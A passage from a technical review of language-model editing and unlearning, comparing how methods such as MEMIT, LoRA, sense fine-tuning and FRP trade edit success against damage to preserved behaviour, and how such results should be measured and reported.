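The texts most at risk are often those that resemble the edit. Hewitt and colleagues tested for this damage with a set of hard negatives for each of their six tasks. For chief executives, the texts lead up to the name of the head of a company outside the training examples, such as WeWork. For stereotypes, the model has to predict a dictionary definition of a group that appeared in training. For pronouns, the texts have already used a pronoun for someone, such as "her" for a nurse, and the model should stay consistent with it. For verb agreement, the texts are ordinary sentences with the same nouns and verbs, including some that use a trained verb such as "petition" as a noun.

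The score is the change in loss on the correct ending of each text, so a negative number means that the edit improved the prediction. The losses are for whole endings, not single tokens. These are the averages over the six sets, where "senses" on GPT-J again means the combination with the edited Backpack:

| ε | Backpack: full | Backpack: LoRA | Backpack: senses | GPT-J: full | GPT-J: LoRA | GPT-J: senses |
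|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.0001 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On average, LoRA and full fine-tuning did almost no damage, while sense fine-tuning raised the Backpack's loss by 2.2 nats at the loosest budget. Nearly all of that increase came from the stereotype set, where the loss rose by 7.2 nats, and the verb set, where it rose by 5.4. The loss rose by no more than 0.3 on any other set. A rise of 7.2 nats makes a correct definition about 1,300 times less probable. LoRA's average increase of 0.3 was also uneven, with a rise of 2.1 on the stereotype set.

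The loss rose more on the stereotype and verb sets partly because their endings are longer. Before editing, their losses were 52 and 58 nats, compared with 18 or less on the other sets, so the same damage per token adds up to more. But their relative rises were also larger, at 14% and 9% compared with less than 2% on the others. The training objectives may explain the rest, since training on the stereotype and verb tasks can always lower the training loss further by making the unwanted word less probable, while in the other four tasks that loss can't fall below zero.

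In this experiment, the tightest budget also removed the local damage. The rise was 0.0 on the stereotype set and 0.1 on the verb set, while sense fine-tuning kept about two thirds of its gain in verb agreement. Other edits could still cause local damage under a tight budget, because even with ε = 0.00001, the loss can rise by 30 nats per token on a subject that accounts for one token in a million.

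In the Pythia models, damage to hard negatives was mostly negligible compared with the differences between model sizes, but LoRA and full fine-tuning, which otherwise did well, made the models noticeably worse at repeating the right pronoun. MEMIT almost always improved the hard-negative scores slightly. Hewitt and colleagues found this unintuitive and suggest that MEMIT may make all texts resembling the training examples more probable. They also think MEMIT generalises too little, so its good scores on hard negatives may partly reflect edits that had little effect anywhere.

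### Mathematics and code collapse early

The keys (layer inputs) that MEMIT and AlphaEdit protect usually come from Wikipedia, which contains little code or worked mathematics. When Kwon and colleagues made sequential CounterFact edits to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, mathematics and coding scores fell to near zero much sooner than general language ability declined. For Qwen3-8B with keys from Wikipedia, scores on MMLU and a common-sense test stayed near their original levels while mathematics and coding scores collapsed. After a batch of 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, that model solved only 10.9% of GSM8K problems.

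Kwon and colleagues also prove that when an editor writes new facts exactly while changing the weights as little as possible, the reference text affects the solution only through its keys. The loss's sensitivity to the layer's outputs, which CrispEdit takes into account, cancels out of the formula. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are closely related to this ideal editor and also use only the keys, so the choice of text largely determines which abilities they protect.

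The developers of OLMo-2 have published its pretraining mix, which allowed a direct test. Kwon and colleagues made 2,000 edits with MEMIT, taking the keys from three different sources:

| Source of keys | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) | MMLU | Generalisation of edits | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual copy of Wikipedia | 35.2 | 14.0 | 52.7 | 44.3 | 48.1 |
| Wikipedia from the Dolma collection | 37.8 | 23.2 | 55.0 | 38.3 | 46.2 |
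| Pretraining mix | 48.5 | 23.8 | 55.2 | 38.6 | 45.5 |

Switching from the usual copy of Wikipedia to the pretraining mix raised the mathematics score by 13.3 points and the coding score by 9.8. The coding gain probably doesn't come from the broader mix, though, because another copy of Wikipedia gave almost the same coding score. The coding benchmark, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, so each coding score has a standard error of about 3 points.

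The edits also generalised less well with the mix than with the usual Wikipedia keys, so part of the benefit may come from weaker edits. The two lower rows of the table are a fairer comparison because generalisation is nearly equal there, and the mathematics score is still 10.7 points higher with the mix. This is good evidence that the choice of text affects which abilities the model keeps.

Even the pretraining mix may be the wrong text for a chat model, because later training changes what the model writes. Kwon and colleagues therefore have the model generate its own reference text. They start each sample with a random token, because the usual beginning-of-text marker produces too many assistant-style openings such as "Certainly!". With keys from this text, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K after 20,000 edits, instead of 10.9%. They caution that a model with very repetitive output might generate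 too little text about rare abilities. A score may also collapse because the model has lost its formatting rather than its ability to reason.

When the base model generates text by ordinary sampling, its predictions are the true distribution of each next token, so the expected rise in loss on that text equals the KL divergence. Measuring the loss therefore estimates the KL divergence without storing the base model's full predictions. The result is still an average, so a large change on a rare subject can have little effect on it.

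### One benchmark can hold while another collapses

In the CounterFact experiments of Ikram and colleagues, plain fine-tuning wasn't the only method that ruined GSM8K while leaving MMLU nearly intact. Adam-NSCL, which fine-tunes a model while projecting the gradient away from the directions that common layer inputs use most, did the same. The other benchmarks also fared very differently from one another:

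| Score | Before editing | Adam-NSCL | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.5 | 68.6 | 67.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.7 | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 58.0 | 39.5 | 40.0 |
| IFEval | 69.3 | 22.8 | 22.7 |
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 16.5 | 18.0 |

These benchmark scores show that a model can keep its knowledge of exam subjects after an edit that ruins its arithmetic and its ability to follow instructions. They don't prove that either model stayed within the loss budget, and both may have been far outside it.

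A likely reason is that MMLU only requires the model to choose among given answers, whereas GSM8K and IFEval require a longer response, in which errors accumulate. Suppose a worked solution has 100 tokens and any wrong token ruins it. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.997 solves 74% of the problems, and lowering that probability to 0.983 reduces the share to 18%. This drop resembles the collapse in the table, but it raises the loss on such solutions by only 0.014 nats per token.

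In a corpus where worked solutions make up 0.6% of the tokens, this would add about 0.00008 nats to the average loss, or 28% of the allowance at ε = 0.0001. Real errors aren't independent, and a model can recover from some of them, so the calculation is only an illustration. But it shows that a model could lose most of its score on a benchmark without exceeding that allowance.

### Separate budgets for each domain

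The direct remedy is to set a limit for every domain d that matters:

$$\frac{L_d(\theta)}{L_d(\theta_0)} \le 1+\varepsilon_d$$

Here L_d is the mean loss on text from domain d. If ε_d is the same for every domain, this becomes a worst-case budget, because the domain with the largest relative rise in loss determines whether the model passes. A large drop in loss on web pages can no longer offset a rise on mathematics.

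Checking a separate limit for each domain takes more text. By the 18/b rule, detecting a rise of 0.0003 nats takes about 60,000 tokens from each domain, however rare the domain is, so 20 domains need 1.2 million. Sampling each domain separately takes far less text than random sampling, which would need 60 million tokens to include 60,000 from a domain with a 0.1% share. When Kwon and colleagues estimated keys for the pretraining mix, they took 100,000 tokens from each of its five parts and weighted the results, because a proportional sample of 100,000 tokens would have included only about 100 from Wikipedia.

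Testing more domains also produces more false alarms. Suppose an edited model uses half of its allowance in each of 20 domains, and the standard error is a third of the allowance. The measured rise in loss will then exceed the limit in any given domain about 7% of the time. If the errors are independent, a model that meets every limit will fail at least one test about 75% of the time. Using more text per domain makes false alarms less frequent by reducing the standard error.

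Tight limits can also rule out useful edits. In the chemistry example, applying ε = 0.0001 to the domain itself cuts the permitted rise in loss from 0.3 nats to 0.0003. The gain from an edit grows roughly with the square root of its budget, so an edit whose side effects fall entirely on chemistry could achieve only about a thirtieth as much. Corrections to facts about chemistry would probably be the most restricted.

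A reasonable compromise is to keep ε = 0.0001 for the whole corpus and set a looser limit, such as 0.01, for each domain. The loss on chemistry could then rise by at most 0.03 nats, a tenth of what the corpus-wide limit alone would allow. By the same rule, about 600 tokens would be enough to detect a rise of that size, although several thousand would be safer. The corpus-wide limit would still catch small losses spread over many domains.

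Someone still has to list the domains, and any domain they forget is unprotected. An editor could instead limit the average rise in loss over the 1% of documents that the edit harms most. This requires no list, and reading those documents may reveal what the model has lost. But even a harmless edit has a worst 1% of documents. If the changes in document loss are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 nats, the loss on those documents will rise by an average of 0.027 nats. The limit therefore has to be far looser than a limit on the overall mean. Measuring this average precisely also takes a much larger corpus, because it uses only a hundredth of the documents.

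### Protecting text close to the edit

An editor could also require the edited model to pass a test on hard negatives. This would check the places where damage is most likely, but every new edit needs new texts. Hewitt and colleagues used ChatGPT to help write most of their hard negatives. They set no pass mark because it was unclear how much change to allow.

Protecting nearby text can also weaken the edit, because a change that affects one text will usually affect similar texts. Suppose the edit gradient and the gradient for a neighbouring text point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.95 between them. Removing the component of the edit gradient that lies along the neighbour's gradient leaves only 31% of the edit gradient's length.

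Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, study this conflict in unlearning. They divide the data to be kept into adjacent examples, which resemble the data to be forgotten, and remote examples, which do not. In one experiment, an image network sorts pictures into 20 broad categories, including fish. The aim is to make it stop recognising aquarium fish while it continues to recognise four other kinds of fish and 95 unrelated classes. The table gives accuracy on test pictures:

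| Method | Aquarium fish (lower is better) | Other fish | Unrelated classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the data to be kept | 62.3 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
| DELETE, an earlier unlearning method | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Method of Cheng and colleagues | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

DELETE removed the model's ability to recognize aquarium fish, along with nearly all of its ability to recognize other fish. Yet average accuracy over the 99 retained classes fell only from 85.1% to 78.9%, because just four of those classes were fish. Fine-tuning preserved recognition of the other fish but was much less effective at removing aquarium fish, which is partly to be expected because it never pushes the network to forget.

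Cheng and colleagues avoid the conflict by editing the model in two stages. In the first stage, they raise the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on the unrelated classes at its original value, using a multiplier that adapts during training. They leave the other fish out of this stage because including them would produce conflicting gradients. In the second stage, they restore accuracy on the other fish, removing from each update the directions that would change the average loss on either the aquarium fish or the unrelated classes.

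Limiting the average loss wasn't enough in the second stage. As the network relearned the other fish, it also began to recognise the aquarium fish that looked most like them. The average loss on aquarium fish stayed stable because the loss on the remaining aquarium fish pictures rose. Accuracy on aquarium fish ended at 14.3%, so relearning the other fish had partly reversed the intended change.

Cheng and colleagues fixed this by also penalising changes in the distribution of losses. They sort the losses from before and after the second stage, giving a₁ ≤ … ≤ a_N and b₁ ≤ … ≤ b_N, and compute the Wasserstein-2 distance:

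$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

If four pictures each have a loss of 5 nats and an update changes the losses to 0, 0, 10 and 10, the mean stays at 5, but the W₂ distance between the old and new losses is 5. With a W₂ penalty, accuracy on aquarium fish fell to 2.3%, but accuracy on the other fish was also lower, at 78.2% instead of 87.0%.

A degradation budget could use a similar limit, but with each document's loss before the edit paired with its loss after, instead of sorting the losses. Sorting discards which text had which loss. If an edit made the model worse at French and equally better at German, so that the two sets of losses swapped, W₂ would be zero. However, the paired measure counts improvements as damage, much as a KL budget does.

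The conflict may be milder in model editing than in unlearning. An edit usually has to move a probability past a threshold, whereas Cheng and colleagues try to maximize the loss on the forgotten data. Their experiments also use classifiers rather than models that generate text.

One of those classifiers processes language, and the task of editing it was much like correcting a stereotype. Toxic sentences about LGBTQ people were labelled as normal in its training data, and Cheng and colleagues wanted to correct this without making the classifier worse at judging harmless sentences about the same group. Their method cut the share of toxic test sentences that the classifier called normal from 78.1% to 14.3%. Accuracy on the harmless sentences fell from 95.5% to 85.9%, while accuracy on all other sentences hardly changed, at 85.2% compared with 85.6%. A limit that allowed no loss on the harmless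 sentences would have ruled out this correction.

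## How should edit success and preserved behaviour be reported together?

Suppose editor A succeeds on 90% of edits and scores 80 out of 100 for preserved behaviour, while editor B succeeds on 60% and scores 99.9. The harmonic mean of the two scores is 84.7 for A and 75.0 for B, which puts A first. A rule that requires a preservation score of at least 99 admits only B. Researchers use four reporting formats, and each answers a different question:

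| Format | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Combined score | Which editor is best if success can make up for damage at the rate built into the formula? |
| Success at a fixed budget | Which editor achieves most without exceeding a given amount of damage? |
| Damage at a fixed success rate | Which editor does least harm when the edit has to work? |
| Trade-off curve | How much success does each editor offer at each level of damage? |

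### One combined score

The harmonic mean of a success score a and a preservation score b is 2ab/(a + b). It stays close to the lower of the two, so an editor can't rank highly if either score is low. But once preservation is high, further reductions in damage barely change it. Suppose preservation is scored as 100(1 − ε) and B's success rate stays at 60. A model at the edge of the ball for ε = 0.001 then scores 74.97, and one at the edge for ε = 0.00001 scores 75.00. Reducing the damage a hundredfold adds 0.03 points, while raising the success rate by one point adds 0.8.

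Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, gives combined scores for several editors on CounterFact. Each is the harmonic mean of success on the edited prompt, success on paraphrases and preservation of neighbouring facts. ROME scored 98, 77 and 85, for a mean of 85.8, and MEMIT scored 86, 50 and 93, for a mean of 70.8. Two of the three scores measure success, which helps ROME. A rule that required at least 90 on neighbouring facts would have admitted MEMIT and excluded ROME. (Picozzi offers these figures as context, not as a controlled ranking.)

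Picozzi's editor changes an internal activation while the model runs, but only if a gate classifies the prompt as being about the edited subject. The combined score was 92.5 with a gate that looks for the subject's name and 89.0 with a trained classifier. However, the name rule recognised only 32% of the subjects' other names, while the classifier recognised 99.3%. Someone whose users rarely type the full official name might well prefer the classifier despite its lower score.

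A combined score can also penalise an editor for the base model's mistakes. In another of Picozzi's tests, the unedited model scored 81.6 on neighbouring facts, so an editor with perfect success and no side effects would get a combined score of 93.0. Picozzi's editor got 92.8, almost the maximum.

### Success at a fixed budget

The degradation ball caps the damage an edit may do, but an editor may not use the whole allowance. A stricter comparison includes only models with equal damage. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) claim in *Distance Is Not Enough* that an unlearning method called FRP has an advantage at equal damage. FRP zeroes the weights that matter much more for the data to forget than for the data to keep. They then briefly fine-tune the unlearned model, which they call a relearning attack, and measure how much of the forgotten knowledge returns.

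Four of their models based on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had nearly the same general utility before the attack. The results are averages over three kinds of attack and several amounts of forgotten data:

| Method | Utility before attack | Extraction score after attack (lower is better) | Utility after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.498 | 0.320 | 0.598 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.248 | 0.583 |
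| Selective Pruning | 0.486 | 0.203 | 0.513 |
| FRP | 0.494 | 0.157 | 0.517 |

FRP resists relearning best in this group. But the relearning attack also restored much of the utility that GradDiff and NPO had lost, so the four models no longer match on utility. Matching them after the attack instead would mean comparing different checkpoints.

The main results from Chen and colleagues don't establish their claim that FRP leads at every matched level of utility. On the 3-billion-parameter model, NPO had a utility of 0.663 and an extraction score of 0.188, while the better-preserved of the two FRP models had 0.555 and 0.151. If we required a utility of at least 0.6, both FRP models would be excluded and NPO would win. On a 14-billion-parameter model, FRP lowered the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, a larger drop than with either competing method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this loss and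 describe FRP as a trade-off, not as better on both measures.

Reporting edit success at a single budget is most misleading when two editors' success curves cross just beyond it. Suppose that at ε = 0.0001, editor C succeeds on 50% of edits and editor D on 48%, but at ε = 0.00015, C succeeds on 52% and D on 70%. A reader who saw only the results at 0.0001 would choose C. Yet few people could explain why they would accept a 0.01% rise in loss but not a 0.015% rise, and most would want to know how much better D does at the larger budget. Measurement error makes this worse, since a model slightly over the limit can appear to be within it.

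Reporting results at several budgets helps only if the budgets are close enough together. In the 2024 experiments on GPT-J, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning at a budget of 0.0001 and slightly worse at 0.001, so any crossover could be anywhere in that tenfold range.

### Damage at a fixed success rate

Someone who has to remove a dangerous medical answer may care more that the edit works than that it does little damage, and so may want damage measured only once the edit succeeds. *Backward Lens* (2024) used an early version of this design. For edits to a single weight matrix of GPT-2-XL, it tried a range of learning rates, chose the smallest one that made the edit succeed, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text at that rate.

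Picozzi made 100 edits to GPT-2-XL and matched the methods at a probability of 0.5 for the new answer. In matched comparisons of this kind, Picozzi uses binary search to find the step size that produces the required effect. The remaining difference is the KL divergence on unrelated prompts:

| Step | Median KL divergence on unrelated prompts | Edits that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.872 | 100% |
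| Without preconditioning | 1.217 | 100% |
| Euclidean | 3.700 | 94% |

The Fisher step divides the gradient by the curvature of the model's predictions, so it resembles H⁻¹g, the best direction for a fixed budget. The Euclidean step weights all directions in the activation space equally.

Six of the 100 Euclidean edits never reached the target. If those six would have been the most damaging, the median over all 100 edits would fall at about the 54th percentile of the 94 that worked, so leaving out the failures would change little. If only 60 edits had worked, the median over all 100 would, under the same assumption, fall at the 84th percentile of those 60, and leaving out the failures would make the method look much safer than it is. A report in this format therefore needs to give the success rate alongside the damage.

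The definition of equal success matters too. In a second comparison, on 30 edits to the smaller GPT-2, Picozzi matched the Fisher and Euclidean steps on a rise of 5 in log-odds. Both steps achieved that rise on every edit, but the Euclidean step caused 10.6 times as much divergence on other tokens (95% interval 8.5 to 13.4). A rise of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148, which turns odds of 1 to 100 into about 3 to 2 in favour, but odds of 1 to 10,000 into only 1 to 67. Equal shifts therefore don't mean that equally many edits succeed.

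This format also doesn't show whether the least harmful editor is harmless enough. The Fisher step's KL divergence of 0.872 nats is nearly 3,000 times the rise in loss that ε = 0.0001 allows at a base loss of 3.0. KL divergence isn't interchangeable with loss, and it was measured here on unrelated prompts rather than a reference corpus, but a gap that large suggests that even the best of these three steps would fail a tight budget if the step were applied to all text. The gate prevents most of that harm in the full system.

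To compare A and B this way, we would weaken A until it also succeeded on 60% of edits, perhaps by interpolating its weights towards the base model's. If its preservation score then rose above 99.9, A would preserve behaviour better than B at the same success rate, even though A fails the 99% rule at full strength.

### The whole trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots success against damage over many settings for each method. If one method's curve is higher at every level of damage, that method also ranks first in the other three formats, as long as each method runs at its best setting for the format. If the curves cross, which method ranks first can depend on the format or budget.

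*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) plots such curves for three ways of teaching facts to a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method replaces one feed-forward layer with a table of a million memory slots, and each token reads only a few of them. Training updates only the slots that the new text uses much more than general text does. Sense fine-tuning selects its vectors in a similar way.

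In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 facts from the trivia dataset TriviaQA in sequence. The model's F1 score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory. They also varied the settings and plotted TriviaQA scores against scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, and found that sparse memory learned more and forgot less than the other two methods.

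For these curves, Lin and colleagues tried four learning rates for full fine-tuning, 12 combinations of settings for sparse memory and at least 36 for LoRA. Trying more settings makes a method look better, because the best of several noisy scores tends to rise with their number. If all settings were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of one point, the best score would be too high by an average of 1.0 points with 4 settings, 1.6 with 12 and 2.1 with 36. LoRA had the most attempts and still lost to sparse memory, so this bias can't explain that result.

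Full fine-tuning may have been tested at too few usable learning rates. Lin and colleagues left out runs in which learning failed, including those with learning rates above 0.000005, which made the model worse at both tasks than before training. That removed two of the four rates. The next rate they tried above 0.000005 was four times higher, so a better one could lie in between. Plotting the failed runs, or at least counting them, would let readers see where a method stops working.

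The memory model also started with better scores than the ordinary one, which Lin and colleagues attribute to better retention of knowledge during pretraining. Plotting each method's change from its own base model would separate this initial advantage from the effect of training.

Some researchers reduce the curve to the area under it. Picozzi reports that the area under the damage curve was 1.57 times as large for ordinary low-rank training with a tuned KL penalty as for a version that uses curvature (95% interval 1.14 to 1.98). The area is convenient, but it depends on the range of success rates included and can't show whether two methods' curves cross.

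### The test of success can matter more than the budget

Many editing papers measure success with teacher forcing. If the new answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the tester supplies "Wilhelm" before checking "Conrad", even if the model would have written something else. Suppose the model gets each of the three words right 80% of the time when the earlier ones are correct. It scores 80% under teacher forcing but writes the full name only 51% of the time.

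*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that Ikram and colleagues call WILD. The edited model receives an instruction and a question and writes its own answer until it produces a stop token. GPT-4o-mini then marks the whole answer right or wrong. Yang and colleagues edited three models with up to six methods, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. Average success was about 96% on every dataset under the usual test, but under WILD it was 55.7% on CounterFact, 43.8% on ZsRE and 38.9% on QAEdit, a new set of questions that the unedited models had answered wrongly.

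They also changed the parts of the test one at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while WISE and GRACE store edits in extra memory outside the original weights.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test with teacher forcing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
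| Add an instruction to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Let the model write its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Have a model judge the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

Removing teacher forcing lowered the scores by 8 to 38 points. The last change, letting the answer run past the length of the correct one, lowered them more for every method except GRACE. The usual test cuts the answer off at that length, which hides anything the model writes afterwards. One edited model kept repeating Röntgen's name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the target "April 1st" and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

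Under its instructions, the judge marks a repeated answer as wrong. That is reasonable from a user's point of view, but if a model gives the new fact and then doesn't stop, the edit has arguably damaged its preserved behaviour. It would be more informative to report separately how often the answer contains the new fact and how often the model ends the answer properly.

A degradation budget cannot make up for a weak success test. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8B, GRACE had 99.9% success and 100% locality under the usual test, so it would do well in any of the four formats. Under free generation, it still left unrelated answers alone (100% locality), but only 1.8% of its edits succeeded.

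Tests of preserved behaviour can be too lenient in the same way. For FT-M on the same model and dataset, locality was 91.7% under the usual test but 61.0% under free generation.

Changing the test for edit success can reorder methods as well as lower their scores. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) edited GPT-J with 16 CounterFact facts at a time and compared MEMIT, LoRA and two methods that put the new facts in the prompt. MEMIT came first, at 86.6%, when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. It came last, at 31.2%, when each token of the new answer had to be the model's most probable next token, and third, at 46.2%, when the new answer had to appear in generated text.

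Free generation is also hard to score. Pohl and colleagues searched the generated text for the right answer, which sometimes appeared by accident. When asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, one model named the Italian Parliament, then mentioned three sentences later that he was born in Rome. The search counted "Rome" as a correct answer. A model judge avoids this error, but *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) warns that judges can be biased when the target answer has fewer than five tokens, as most do in editing datasets. Exact matching is no better, because it rejects synonyms.

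Papers still measure edit success differently. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) keeps CounterFact's usual test, which requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one, whereas *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) requires the new answer to be the most probable of all. Both call the result efficacy. If the new answer has a probability of 30%, the old one 10% and some third answer 40%, the edit passes the first test and fails the second. *EtCon* (2025) uses a judge to assess full generated answers, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports teacher-forced and free-generation results side by side, which makes its results easier to compare with older work.

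The success test of Hewitt and colleagues falls between these. It sets a threshold on the probability of the whole correct name, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so supplying the earlier tokens doesn't inflate it. But the threshold for a name is at most 20%, so a model can pass and still usually write something else. Nobody seems to have checked what the rankings within the degradation ball would be under free generation.

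### What a comparable report should state

Another team can compare its editor with a published one only if the report includes the following:

- **Corpus.** Name the reference texts and give their size, the base model's loss on them, and which portions the researchers used for training, for choosing settings and for the final check.
- **Budget.** Give ε, say whether it limits loss or KL divergence, and say whether the baseline is the original model or the version before the latest edit. Give the measured rise as well, since two models inside the same ball may have used very different shares of the allowance.
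- **Measurement error.** Give the standard error of the paired difference in loss, with documents as the units, and the number format used for the computation. A result of "within budget" should mean that the upper confidence limit is below the ceiling.
- **Search effort.** List the settings and ranges tried for each method, the number of failed runs, and whether each method could scale its edit down to fit the budget.
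- **Success test.** Describe the prompts, the stopping rule and the threshold or judge. Include the unedited model's score, and report free generation even if teacher-forced results are needed for comparison with older papers.
- **Several budgets.** Report success at the main budget and at others on both sides of it, about a factor of three apart, with losses on hard negatives at each. For a main budget of 0.0001, that means at least 0.00003 and 0.0003.
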